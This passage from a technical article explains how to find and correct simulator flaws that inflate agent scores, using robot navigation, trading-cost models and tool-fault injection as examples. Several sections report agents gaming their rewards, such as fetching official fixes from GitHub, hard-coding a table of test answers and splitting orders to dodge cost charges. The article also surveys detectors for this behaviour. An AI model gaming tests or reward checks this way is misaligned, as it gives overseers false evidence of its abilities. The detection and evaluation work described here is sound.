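| Shrinks | Stays small | The lost reward was simulator-only, or the repaired simulator is harder to learn in | Estimate the best achievable score |
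| Holds or shrinks | Exceeds the original lead | The agent found a better method, or a new flaw that the repair may have introduced | Read its best episodes |
| Holds | Shrinks | Training went badly | Repeat it with different random seeds |

For the purchasing agent, full recovery would mean saving 11.50 dollars per order, 5 dollars more than the script saves in the repaired simulator. If the agent stays at 9 dollars instead, the company has good evidence that 2.50 dollars of the lead was simulator-only. If it rose to 10 dollars, that figure would be 1.50 dollars. The 2.50 dollars of lead that remain when the agent stays at 9 dollars may be real skill or may depend on the simulator's other flaws.

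A failure to recover is the hardest result to interpret. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, argues that realistic constraints can impede learning by hampering a policy's exploration. An agent might therefore stay at 9 dollars even though good strategies still exist, because they have become harder to find. This explanation is less likely if the agent still fails to recover with longer training, several random seeds and stock limits that are introduced gradually.

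A more informative check is to estimate the best score any policy could get after the repair. The purchasing simulator's audit function already computes the lowest possible cost of each order. If the average saving at that cost is $9.20, the agent has almost nothing left to learn. If it is $14, the agent's failure to recover is weak evidence.

Partsey and colleagues made such an estimate for navigation. Their score, SPL, is zero for a failed episode. For a successful one, it is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, with a maximum of one. Their agent with perfect GPS averaged 80 percent. A planner that could see the whole map scored only 84 percent under the same conditions, because noisy movements knocked it off course too, which suggests that the agent had little room to improve.

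### The robots that slid along walls

The study in which virtual robots learned to slide along walls is an early example of a repair test. Kadian and colleagues ran it mainly to answer a broader question, whether a navigation model that beats another in simulation also beats it on a real robot.

The researchers set up a lab room of 6.5 by 10 meters with cardboard obstacles in three layouts, from easy to hard. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into the simulator Habitat, so that each real test had a virtual copy. They trained nine navigation models entirely in simulations of other buildings. The models differed in their visual input (color images, a depth sensor, or depth estimated from color images) and in the training simulator's settings. Each model attempted five routes in each layout, three times in the simulator and three times on the robot, for 810 runs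 in total. The robot runs took 40.5 hours.

Under the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, all but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation. On the robot, their success rates varied widely. Kadian and colleagues summarized the mismatch with the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores across models. If model $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, and bars denote averages over the models, it is

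$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(r_i-\bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar{r})^2}}$$

A value near 1 means that models with higher simulated scores also tend to do better in reality, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores help little in choosing between models. The value for success rates was 0.18.

One reason was that Habitat let a virtual robot slide along a wall after hitting it at an angle, whereas the real robot's bump sensors stop it on contact. Video games commonly allow sliding because it makes characters easier to steer. The simulator also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if the robot had slid around a corner. Robots could therefore take routes that seemed to cut through walls and were shorter than the best legal route.

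The researchers switched sliding off in the simulator and tested the same nine models again. The correlation for success rose to 0.844, and the correlation for SPL rose from 0.603 to 0.875. Of the 36 possible pairs of models, the number that the simulator ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from nine to five.

The published averages also make it possible to calculate an excess loss. Three models had trained with sliding on, and the other six, which had trained with it off, can serve as the reference. These are their mean SPL scores in the lab and its virtual copy:

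| | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Lead | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Switching sliding off halved the lead of the models trained with it, and the remaining lead was close to the one on the real robot. In this case, the repair test would have given a good forecast before anyone turned the robot on. The excess loss was greater in a larger set of scanned homes and offices full of furniture, where the models trained with sliding lost 0.27 and the others lost 0.17.

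The groups are small, however, and individual models differ widely from the averages. One model trained with sliding fell from 0.80 to 0.44 after the repair but scored 0.58 on the robot. Only the models trained without sliding were also trained with noisy movements, so the excess loss cannot be attributed to sliding alone. The best single model on the real robot was trained without sliding, but the models trained with it did slightly better there on average, so a policy that exploits a flaw can still be the better choice.

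The correlation does not measure the fidelity gap, because a simulator that overrates every model by 20 points would still have a perfect correlation of 1. The estimate of 0.844 is also imprecise because it comes from only nine models, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. Kadian and colleagues also tried 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise and reported the one with the highest correlation, so choosing the best result may have inflated the figure by chance.

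The winning combination had no movement noise, even though real robots don't move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model, which came from measurements of the same type of robot, did not match the conditions in their lab. Adding a realistic feature can make a simulator less predictive if the details are wrong.

A later version of the navigation benchmark disabled sliding, but the broader problem persists. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for reinforcement learning research, reports that policies exploited the simulator's inaccuracies in early experiments.

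### When a repair moves the agent to another flaw

An agent may respond to the closing of one loophole by using another. After Zarov and colleagues removed the later Git history from one of their coding environments, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the official fix from GitHub instead. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest.

Simulated physics has the same problem. Dharna and colleagues recount how agents playing hide-and-seek on an endless plain learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The designers then enclosed the playing area. The seekers later learned to ride on boxes to get into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new boundary walls.

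A small loss after one repair therefore doesn't rule out the flaw as a source of false reward. Suppose a coding agent solves 60 percent of its tasks when it can copy fixes from both the Git history and GitHub. It solves 58 percent without the history, 57 percent without GitHub and 15 percent without either. Removing one leak lowers the score by only 2 or 3 points, but removing both lowers it by 45. A language-model agent can switch from one leak to the other in the middle of an episode, so it may compensate for a repair even without retraining.

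The effect of one flaw can also depend on another. In the purchasing simulator, a price that is too low saves the agent far more if the supplier has unlimited stock. Correcting either the price or the stock removes much of the same false saving, so adding the two losses would count that saving twice.

To deal with both kinds of interaction, engineers can repair all the suspected flaws at once and then restore them one at a time. In the coding example, restoring the Git history alone brings the score from 15 back to 57 percent, exposing a leak that looked trivial when engineers repaired it separately. Engineers should retrain and retest the agent after each change, because it may need practice to find whichever exploit still works.

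Repairs last longer when they address the general property the engineers want instead of one trick. Zarov and colleagues rewarded agents for writing a C compiler from scratch. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the answers in a table. The graders already renamed variables and changed the spacing to catch such tables, but this table ignored both. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Deeper changes to the code, such as redundant parentheses, made the table fail 98.6 percent of the time. The team thinks the complete fix is to generate new test programs for every build.

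The stock limit in the purchasing simulator needs the same care. It has to cover everything the agent buys from a supplier until new stock arrives, so that the agent can't get around the limit by splitting its purchases into small orders.

### Finding a suspect when no flaw is known

Engineers need to identify a suspected simulator flaw before they can run a repair test. If an agent's score looks too good and nothing on the audit list explains it, they can examine the agent's behavior for signs of a flaw.

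In the StarCraft II environment, rewards rose steadily and the researchers thought training was going well. Only when they watched the games did they discover that agents were handing their armies to the game's built-in AI. Every one to three days, Zarov and colleagues reconstructed what agents had built in the three best sessions of each environment and checked what it did. One supposed Rust database server actually launched a server written in Python. They report that they found many types of flaw this way before anyone found them by reviewing code.

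They also looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that agents had found a constant answer that scored well. In an environment for building a WebAssembly interpreter, a program that printed "error" for every input got 75 percent of the best honest score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score.

**Locating where reward concentrates.** Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the average number of times per episode that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $R(s,a)$ be the reward for doing so. The agent's lead over the reference is then

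$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_0) = \sum_{s,a}\left[\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\right]R(s,a)$$

Each term is how much one kind of behavior contributes to the lead. The company would group orders by size, supplier and amount of data. If the largest tenth of orders has an average lead of 25 dollars, those orders contribute 2.50 dollars of the overall 5-dollar lead, and order filling is an obvious candidate for the flaw. Behavior that the reference never shows is also worth checking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports how much of a policy's activity is of this kind.

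**Detecting anomalous policies.** Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tried to automate the search by measuring how far a policy departs from a trusted one. They ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities that each policy would assign to the possible actions in the same situation. One of their measures was the Hellinger distance, which they define for action probabilities $p_a$ and $q_a$ as

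$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a\left(\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{q_a}\right)^2$$

The distance between the two policies' action probabilities is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the policies would never choose the same action. If the purchasing agent picks supplier A 90 percent of the time and supplier B otherwise, while the trusted policy picks B 90 percent of the time and A otherwise, the distance is 0.4. The agent's anomaly score is the average or range of these distances over an episode.

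The researchers tested three such detectors on four traffic tasks and one pandemic task, with 10 to 23 policies in each. They measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random problematic policy a higher score than a random acceptable one, which is 50 percent for guessing. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. On the pandemic task, the average Hellinger distance scored 59.5 percent and the range 88.1 percent, but on one traffic task the average scored 74.6 percent and the range 57.1 percent.

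These tasks had faulty rewards rather than faulty simulators, so they apply here partly by analogy. Pan and colleagues did find one simulator bug, in an Atari game that rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive without shooting. Some agents found a way to freeze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

Distance from a trusted policy is a limited measure because an agent that has learned to do the job better must also behave differently. Comparing actions can also miss small differences that lead to very different situations. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore compare how often policies reach each situation and what they do there. In experiments that included Pan and colleagues' environments, they trained agents with a penalty for departing from a trusted policy. True performance improved in every environment when the penalty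 was based on the situations reached, whereas a penalty based only on actions was hard to tune in some. These results are about preventing exploitation, so they only indirectly support using the measure to detect it.

Newer detectors look for suspicious behavior in the episodes themselves. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) tested automated detectors in 15 environments. The detectors caught 81.7 percent of reward hacking cases, and 78.4 percent of their alarms were correct.

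Other researchers use a language model to look for reward hacking in transcripts. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built a set of 517 synthetic coding transcripts, 249 of them honest. The best model's detection score was 45 percent when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63 percent when it compared them in groups. The score reflects both missed cases and false alarms. For the purchasing agent, this suggests showing the reviewing model several attempts at the same order side by side.

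Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, got much higher figures on a broader collection of 5,021 examples. Their best detector had an AUROC of 96.2 percent. But of the detectors they tested on every source, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of agents using tools than on the other material. These four did worst on tampering with the test environment, judging only 54 to 72 percent of examples correctly. The estimates are rough because that category had at most 43 examples, but it is the category closest to exploiting a simulator.

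Engineers can measure how well they detect flaws by planting one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes how to build loopholes into an environment so that a program can determine with certainty whether an agent has used them. The company could add a fictitious supplier whose bolt price drops to zero on Tuesdays, train a disposable copy of the agent, and see whether its reviewers notice the flaw.

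## Charging for costs and delays the simulator leaves out

Limiting the suppliers' stock cut the purchasing agent's lead over the scripted buyer from 5 dollars per order to 2.50. But requests for quotes are still free and instant in the simulator, and the agent sends more of them than the script does. The company could rebuild the simulator so that every request takes somebody's time, but it is usually quicker to estimate what a request costs and subtract that from the recorded savings. Traders routinely correct backtests this way. Applying the method to agents that use tools is mostly an analogy with trading, although software engineers have long tested systems by making parts of them fail on purpose.

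### From the recorded price to the price paid

Suppose a strategy buys 10,000 shares when a signal appears and sells them a few days later. The recorded price at the signal is $50, and in the backtest it then rises by 0.3 percent on average, for a profit of $1,500 per trade. Working through the costs in the order they arise shows what a real trader would have earned.

The price moves between the signal and the order, and it tends to move against the agent because other traders are acting on similar information. If it rises by 3 cents before an order to buy 10,000 shares reaches the market, the delay costs $300.

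The next cost is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer is offering (the bid) and the lowest a seller will accept (the ask). A simple backtest may trade at the midpoint. If the spread is 2 cents, buying immediately costs a cent per share more than that, or $100 for 10,000 shares. The trader can instead name a better price and wait, but the order may not fill. *Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the two choices for a simulated sale of bitcoin. Selling at once always went through, but at a poor average price. Waiting improved the average when the order filled, but otherwise the seller had to accept whatever the market offered at the end.

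Traders pay fees to brokers, exchanges and tax authorities. At half a cent per share, these add $50 for 10,000 shares. The investment club BSIC notes in *Transaction Cost Modelling* (2025) that commissions are usually small for quantitative traders, who bring brokers a lot of business.

The last cost is market impact, the change in price that the order itself causes. A large order uses up the shares on offer at the best price, then fills the rest at worse prices. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a test of trading programs written by a language model, gives an example from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens. A program ordered ten contracts when the best price was 25 cents. It got 0.63 of a contract at that price and the other 9.37 at 75 cents, for an average of 71.85 cents. A backtest that filled the whole order at the best price would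 have understated the cost by almost two-thirds.

### The square-root formula

Traders seldom have a full record of every offer in the market, so they estimate impact with a formula:

$$I = Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

- $I$ is the price move that the order causes, as a fraction of the price.
- $Q$ is the total size of the order. Institutions split large orders into many small ones, and $Q$ counts all of them together.
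- $V$ is the number of shares the whole market trades in a day.
- $\sigma$ is the stock's daily volatility, the typical size of its price change in a day.
- $Y$ is a constant, usually somewhere near 1, that has to be estimated from data.

Suppose the market trades a million of these shares a day, daily volatility is 2 percent and $Y$ is 1. Buying 10,000 shares then moves the price by $0.02 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 0.002$, or 10 cents. The price follows a square-root curve on the way there too, so the average share costs two-thirds of that, 6.7 cents, and the order costs $667. If the effect of the purchase has faded by the time the trader sells, the full bill is:

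| | Buying | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | $300 | not counted |
| Spread | $100 | $100 |
| Fees | $50 | $50 |
| Market impact | $667 | $667 |
| Total | $1,117 | $817 |

The costs come to about $1,933, so a backtest profit of $1,500 becomes a loss of $433. The same signal would be worth trading with 1,000 shares, where the backtest profit is $150 and the costs are $102. Impact per share grows with the square root of the order size $Q$, so the total cost of impact grows as $Q^{3/2}$, and most strategies stop making money beyond some size.

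### How general the formula is

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the formula on records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They fitted the exponent instead of fixing it at one half. Across 2,299 measurements on heavily traded stocks, it averaged 0.489 with a standard deviation of 0.071. They then simulated the same amount of data with prices that followed the square root exactly, and the fitted exponent again averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. Nearly all the variation between stocks could therefore be measurement noise. Across 1,293 individual traders in the real data, the exponent averaged 0.493.

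Evidence from the United States is more limited. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated an exponent of 0.50 for Apple shares, with a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 0.66. The interval rules out impact proportional to order size, but the study covers only one stock, and Vasaikar had to guess which anonymous trades belonged to the same order.

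Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, who work at an investment firm, say in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) that the square-root impact law holds across asset types, trading venues and periods, typically for orders of up to about a tenth of daily volume. Sato and Kanazawa expect the impact of very small orders to be proportional to their size. If they are right, a square-root charge is too high for those orders.

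Researchers still disagree about what causes the square-root law. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives it from the tendency of traders to remove any predictable pattern in prices. Bouchaud and colleagues object that traders in an anonymous market would have to work out which trades belong together, and they favor a mechanical explanation based on the volumes that buyers and sellers have to match. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports the mechanical view with Tokyo data in which even the small pieces of a large order have a square-root impact. The dispute matters in practice because, on one reading of Bonart's argument, an isolated order should not follow the law, so a strategy that trades rarely would need a different charge. Bouchaud and colleagues say the data they know of don't seem to fit this prediction, though they plan to look again.

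A trader has more reason to worry about $Y$ than about the exponent. $Y$ averaged 0.84 across stocks in Tokyo. For Apple, Vasaikar gives 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for other people's trades that were probably mixed into the reconstructed orders. The hypothetical trade breaks even at a $Y$ of about 0.68, so it loses $20 at 0.69 and earns $447 at 0.34.

### Markets that react to the trader

A cost formula corrects the price the simulated trader pays but doesn't make the market react to its orders. A backtest replays prices from a market in which those orders were never placed, so the next price is the same however much the trader buys, and no other trader withdraws an offer or buys ahead of it. An agent trained on replayed prices can't learn to hide its intentions or to stop when the market reacts against it.

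Reactive market simulators generate prices from the behavior of simulated traders, so the agent's orders affect later prices. Researchers usually write these traders' rules by hand, but Zhang and Yu, in *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, learned them from data. They divided minute-by-minute prices of a Nasdaq-100 fund into rising, falling and flat periods. For each period, they labeled the trades that someone with perfect foresight would have made and trained a small neural network to imitate them. Another network combined the imitators' actions into a price change. They then trained a trading agent in this artificial market, adding its orders to those of the imitators.

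Over 12 test periods the agent returned 1.98 percent on average, compared with 0.96 percent for buying and holding the fund. Its worst fall from a peak averaged 4.97 percent, compared with 9.11 percent. These results are little evidence of whether the simulated reactions were realistic, because the test periods were recorded prices, which again could not react. The network that sets prices had also learned from historical data that didn't include the market's response to an extra order, and the simulator has no order book (the list of standing offers to buy and sell). An agent trained without the simulator did almost exactly as well as buying and holding, so beating that agent was not a demanding test.

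One way to check a reactive simulator is to place orders of different sizes and see whether their price impact grows with the square root of order size. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) reports that a simulated market reproduced this square-root law only when both traders split their large orders and new offers replaced those already taken. A simulator that passes this test may still be wrong in other ways.

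### Strategies that lose their profit

Trading costs reduce returns most for strategies that trade often. *Factor-based deep reinforcement learning for asset allocation* gives figures for stock portfolios that pay a fee of 0.10 percent (10 basis points) of the value they trade. Portfolios that held equal amounts of each stock traded about 1 percent of their value per day and lost 0.25 percent a year to fees. Policies trained by reinforcement learning traded about 2 percent per day and lost 0.4 to 0.5 percent a year. A classical method that kept recalculating the best mix of stocks traded more than 10 percent per day and lost about 2.5 percent a year, which canceled most of its apparent advantage.

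Malamud, Jensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine learning and the implementable efficient frontier* that this is a general problem with machine-learning forecasts. Models that ignore trading costs rely too much on fleeting, small-scale patterns and earn poor returns after those costs. In an example from a 2026 research summary by Swedroe, a signal called short-term reversal, which favors stocks that have just fallen, contributed 41 basis points when the model ignored costs and 3 when it included them.

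*The Low Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Dickerson, Nozawa and Robotti, studies corporate bonds, which may go a long time without trading. Its estimate of trading costs includes both the bid-ask spread and the loss from waiting for a narrower one. After these costs, even recent machine-learning strategies earned no more than their exposure to the bond market would explain.

A few strategies stay profitable at higher trading costs. *TradingMoE* (2026) describes a trading system that turns over more than its whole portfolio every day. In backtests at different cost rates, its return stayed positive up to about 28 basis points per trade, while the returns of its two strongest rivals fell to zero at 13 or 14. Above 30 basis points, every active strategy did worse than holding the Nasdaq index.

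### Re-scoring an agent's recorded episodes

The same method works for agents if the simulator logs their actions. The company lists the costs that the simulator omits, then decides how to charge for each and whether it can subtract the cost afterward or must run the agent again.

| Missing cost | How to charge for it | Is subtraction enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for tools and for running the model | Use the provider's price list | Yes, unless a budget can run out |
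| Human time | Multiply the minutes of work by the wage | Yes, unless people become a bottleneck |
| Latency (waiting for a reply) | Multiply the hours of delay by the cost of late parts | Only if prices and stock stay the same meanwhile |
| Rate limits (caps on the number of requests) | Enforce the real cap in the simulator | No, the agent has to wait or do without |
| Failed calls | Make calls fail as often as real logs show | No, the agent may retry, give up or go elsewhere |

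For the costs that can be subtracted, let $n_k(\pi)$ be the average number of times per episode that policy $\pi$ incurs cost $k$, and let $c_k$ be its price. The re-scored return is

$$J_c(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \sum_k c_k\, n_k(\pi)$$

*AEL* (2026) applies this to language-model agents that manage portfolios. It multiplies the recorded changes in each portfolio by rates of up to 20 basis points and subtracts the result from each period's return.

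Trading studies often leave out the cost of running the model. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that the effect of this cost on returns depends on how much money the agent manages. For the purchasing agent, the effect similarly depends on the size of the order. Model fees of 30 cents per order hardly matter on a $5,000 order but could cancel the saving on a $10 one.

### Break-even cost

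The company may not know exactly what a request costs, but it can calculate how high the cost would have to be to change its decision. In trading, *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) defines the break-even cost as the cost per side (for each purchase or sale) that reduces a strategy's average net return to zero. For an agent, the more useful threshold is the one at which it stops beating the reference policy $\pi_0$:

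$$c^* = \frac{J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_0)}{n(\pi) - n(\pi_0)}$$

Suppose the purchasing agent sends eight requests per order and the scripted buyer sends three. Dividing the agent's lead of $2.50 per order by its five extra requests gives a break-even cost of 50 cents per request.

| Cost per request | Agent's net saving | Script's net saving | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | $9.00 | $6.50 | $2.50 |
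| $0.20 | $7.40 | $5.90 | $1.50 |
| $0.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| $0.80 | $2.60 | $4.10 | −$1.50 |

These are two straight lines when plotted against the cost per request, and they cross at 50 cents. The company should then mark the range of costs it considers plausible. If an employee on $36 an hour spends 20 seconds on each quote, a request costs 20 cents and the agent is still ahead by $1.50. The lead disappears if each quote takes 50 seconds. A manager can find out how long quotes take by timing them.

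The break-even cost is also an estimate. If the agent's lead has a standard error of 25 cents, the break-even cost has a standard error of about 5 cents. When the two policies send nearly the same number of requests, the calculation divides by a difference close to zero, and the break-even cost means very little.

An average of break-even costs can be misleadingly high. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a comparison of eleven stock-ranking models, reports that ten lost money before any costs and the other broke even at a cost of 0.49 basis points. Calculating a break-even cost for each test run and averaging the results gave 1.6 to 5.0 basis points, because this method drops every run that lost money. The purchasing company would make the same mistake if it averaged break-even costs over only the kinds of parts on which the agent beat the script.

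Even an average over all episodes can look good when the typical result is poor. In one large set of trading episodes in AlphaOpsBench, the average return with a 1 percent fee was still positive at 0.2 percent, but the median was slightly negative. A minority of good episodes kept the average above zero.

A crossing also doesn't show that the cheaper policy makes better decisions. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) plots two strategies whose net results cross at a cost of about 31 basis points. Every trade stayed fixed while the cost varied, so the strategy that wins beyond that point wins because it trades less. Likewise, if the scripted buyer wins at 80 cents per request, it has not become better at choosing suppliers.

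### When the agent has to run again

Subtracting costs after a run assumes that the agent would have acted the same way if it had paid them during the run. AlphaOpsBench tested this by calculating the effect of fees on recorded trades, then rerunning the same programs with the fees taken from their accounts as they traded. When each program started with $1,000 in digital currency, the two methods agreed to within a billionth of a dollar. With $20, the fees left some programs short of cash and changed what they could buy. One program lost 20 cents by subtraction but $8.99 in the rerun. Another did better in the rerun than by subtraction because it could no longer afford some losing trades.

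The purchasing agent should therefore run again in a simulator that includes any cost or delay affecting what it sees or can do. If a supplier takes two days to answer, one quote may expire before the others arrive. A fee needs no rerun if the agent never sees it and the fee cannot exhaust the agent's budget.

Retraining instead measures how well an agent could do if it had learned to economize. *Multiperiod bond portfolio optimization with transaction costs using a Markov Decision process* (2026) recalculates the best strategy at each level of cost. As the cost rose from zero to 1 percent, total trading over six months fell from 6.34 to 1.10 times the portfolio's value. The total paid in costs peaked at a rate of about half a percent, because beyond that the strategy cut its trading faster than the rate rose.

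An agent can also learn to economize by choosing cheaper trades. Swedroe reports that strategies designed with costs in mind cut those costs by 66 to 72 percent while cutting their trading by only 25 to 40 percent, so the trades they eliminated must have been especially expensive.

Re-scoring an agent that was trained without these costs can therefore underestimate how well it would do if retrained with them. Suppose three of the purchasing agent's five extra requests together save only 30 cents per order but cost 20 cents each. A retrained agent that drops those three has a lead of 2.20 dollars before costs and pays 40 cents for the two it keeps, so its net lead is 1.80 dollars instead of 1.50.

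### Experiments that make tools fail

The cost of a failed tool call can't be looked up in a price list, so researchers inject failures and observe how the agent responds. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and delays, blocks or corrupts the replies. To choose a realistic mixture of faults, they had a language model classify 57,240 bug reports and related discussions from public tool projects. They then gave 25 tasks to agents built on two open models, one six times the size of the other, in three software frameworks.

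A language model graded the results, and the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 88 to 97 percent of their runs, depending on the model and framework. The faults mostly lowered the quality of the agents' output, so a simulator that only records whether an agent finished would not show most of the damage. The larger model handled faults no better than the smaller one.

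The mixture reflects how often people report each kind of fault, not how often calls fail, so this result doesn't justify taking 60 percent off an agent's simulated score. People also tend to report problems that persist, which is why 91 percent of the faults were permanent. Iannillo and colleagues call the mixture a stress profile for this reason. The fault-injection protocol in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead uses mostly temporary faults, with 30 percent timeouts, 25 percent server errors and 20 percent rate limits. An agent that waits and retries will do well under that protocol, because waiting gets it past a temporary rate limit, but it will waste time on a permanent fault such as a suspended account. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) labels each fault by whether retrying can help.

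How often the faults occur matters as much as their type. The drop of roughly 30 percent that Zhou and colleagues measured in AgentRobustBench applies only after a call has failed. If 2 percent of first calls fail in deployment and do the same damage, the average loss from them is about 0.6 percent. Long tasks are more likely to include a failure. If each call independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, a task with ten calls has a 65 percent chance of at least one failure.

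When the real fault rate is unknown, the company can try several rates and plot the results, as it did for the cost of requests. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) varies the fault rate from 0 to 0.5 per tool step and uses the same set of random seeds for every method it compares. Using the same seeds makes it less likely that one method wins because it happened to encounter fewer faults.

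The log should also record whether each planned fault occurred. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two kinds of fault affected only one tool, and about a quarter of those trials ended without the fault occurring. The researchers excluded all such trials, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. This makes sense for measuring how agents recover, but the company should keep these trials when estimating an agent's average return, because an agent that avoids an unreliable tool in the simulator may avoid it in deployment too.

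Fees are less common in these experiments. AgentRobustBench lists prices, but the agent never has to pay them. Liu and colleagues propose adding hidden usage fees to see whether agents notice what their choices really cost.

### Getting the costs wrong

If the charges are too low, false profit remains. The cause is usually a flat rate, which ignores the size of the order and the chance that nobody will fill it. AlphaOpsBench ran its programs through two market simulators. One assumed that trades were available near recent prices and filled about 96 percent of orders, and the programs earned 0.8 percent on average. The other reconstructed the actual offers in the market and filled about 26 percent of orders, and the programs lost 3.5 percent on average. The two simulators ran different sets of programs and differed in other ways, so fill rates don't explain the whole difference in returns.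 Still, someone who had used only the first simulator would have concluded that nearly all the strategies made money.

Charges that are too high cancel out reward earned through real skill, and this has happened in finance. LeCompte's *Actual Global Stock Trading Frictions* summarizes a study by Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz of $1.7 trillion in institutional trades. The institutions' actual costs were about a tenth of what earlier research had suggested, and market impact was the largest part of those costs. Strategies rejected because of the earlier estimates may have been profitable for a skilled institution, though not necessarily for anyone else. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) concludes that no single cost assumption suits every investor, and recommends testing how results change with the investor's size, share of market volume, urgency and trading venue.

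Counting the same cost twice also overcharges the agent. AlphaOpsBench measures how far large orders push through the available prices. For one program, quadrupling the order size raised this measure from $4.69 to $19.69, but the program bought the same number of contracts and lost the same $32.31. The prices it paid already included the cost, so subtracting the measure would have charged for it twice.

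An agent trained with a cost model can also learn to exploit the model's errors. Suppose a trading simulator applies the square-root formula to each order separately. An agent that splits its 10,000-share purchase into 100 small orders then pays $67 for market impact instead of $667. The formula is meant for the whole purchase, so the saving is not real. The purchasing agent could similarly exploit a flat charge of 20 cents per request by putting questions about forty parts into one long message. The company would record a single charge, which would not cover the afternoon its employee spent reading the reply.

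Engineers can remove the incentive by charging for the underlying quantity, which is the total bought over the day for the trader and minutes of reading for the purchasing company. They can also score the finished agent under a second cost model that it never trained with, such as one that charges by the length of the message. If the agent beats the script under the first model but loses most of that lead under the second, they should read the episodes whose scores differ most between the two.

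## Setting aside situations the simulator models badly

With limited stock and a charge of 20 cents per request, the purchasing agent still saves $1.50 more per order than the scripted buyer. The simulator's one remaining known weakness is that it models some suppliers from only a few past records. The company can't correct those suppliers' prices without more data, and it can't charge the agent for the errors because it doesn't know which prices are too low. But it can calculate how much of the agent's $1.50 lead comes from orders placed with these suppliers, and report the lead without those orders.

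Traders commonly do this with a liquidity filter, which removes assets too thinly traded for the simulated trades to have been possible. Researchers who train robots in learned simulators more often lower the reward for poorly modeled situations during training. The idea of filtering a finished agent's scores is borrowed by analogy from finance.

### How liquidity filters work

A liquidity filter needs a measure of how easily an asset trades and a cutoff. The measure can be as simple as the company's total market value or the recent cost of trading its shares. Amihud's illiquidity measure is the average price change per dollar traded:

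$$\text{ILLIQ} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{|R_d|}{V_d}$$

Here $R_d$ is the stock's return on day $d$, $V_d$ is the dollar value of trading that day, and $D$ is the number of trading days in the month. By this measure, a stock that moves 2 percent on $50,000 of trading is 10,000 times as illiquid as one that moves 2 percent on $500 million.

Cutoffs are mostly set by convention. In *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov try one that drops the smallest 20 percent of stocks by market value and another that drops the 30 percent that have recently cost the most to trade. The second uses only past costs, whereas a filter based on next month's costs would introduce its own look-ahead bias.

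Simulated profit is concentrated in thinly traded assets partly because the recorded price applied to only a few shares, and partly because traders compete less to exploit price patterns there. When a heavily traded share has a predictable price pattern, traders exploit it until it disappears. In a thinly traded share, exploiting the pattern may cost more than it earns, so the pattern stays in the records, where a search algorithm will find it. *Machine Learning and the Cross Section of Asset Returns* (Avramov, 2021) cites a study of 452 published patterns in stock returns. When the study excluded very small companies and weighted the rest by size, 82 percent of the patterns were no longer statistically significant.

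### Machine-learning strategies without the smallest and weakest companies

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2019), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, tested whether the profits of machine-learning strategies survive such filters. Their data cover 21,882 US stocks, and the main test runs from 1987 to 2017. They took several models from earlier research:

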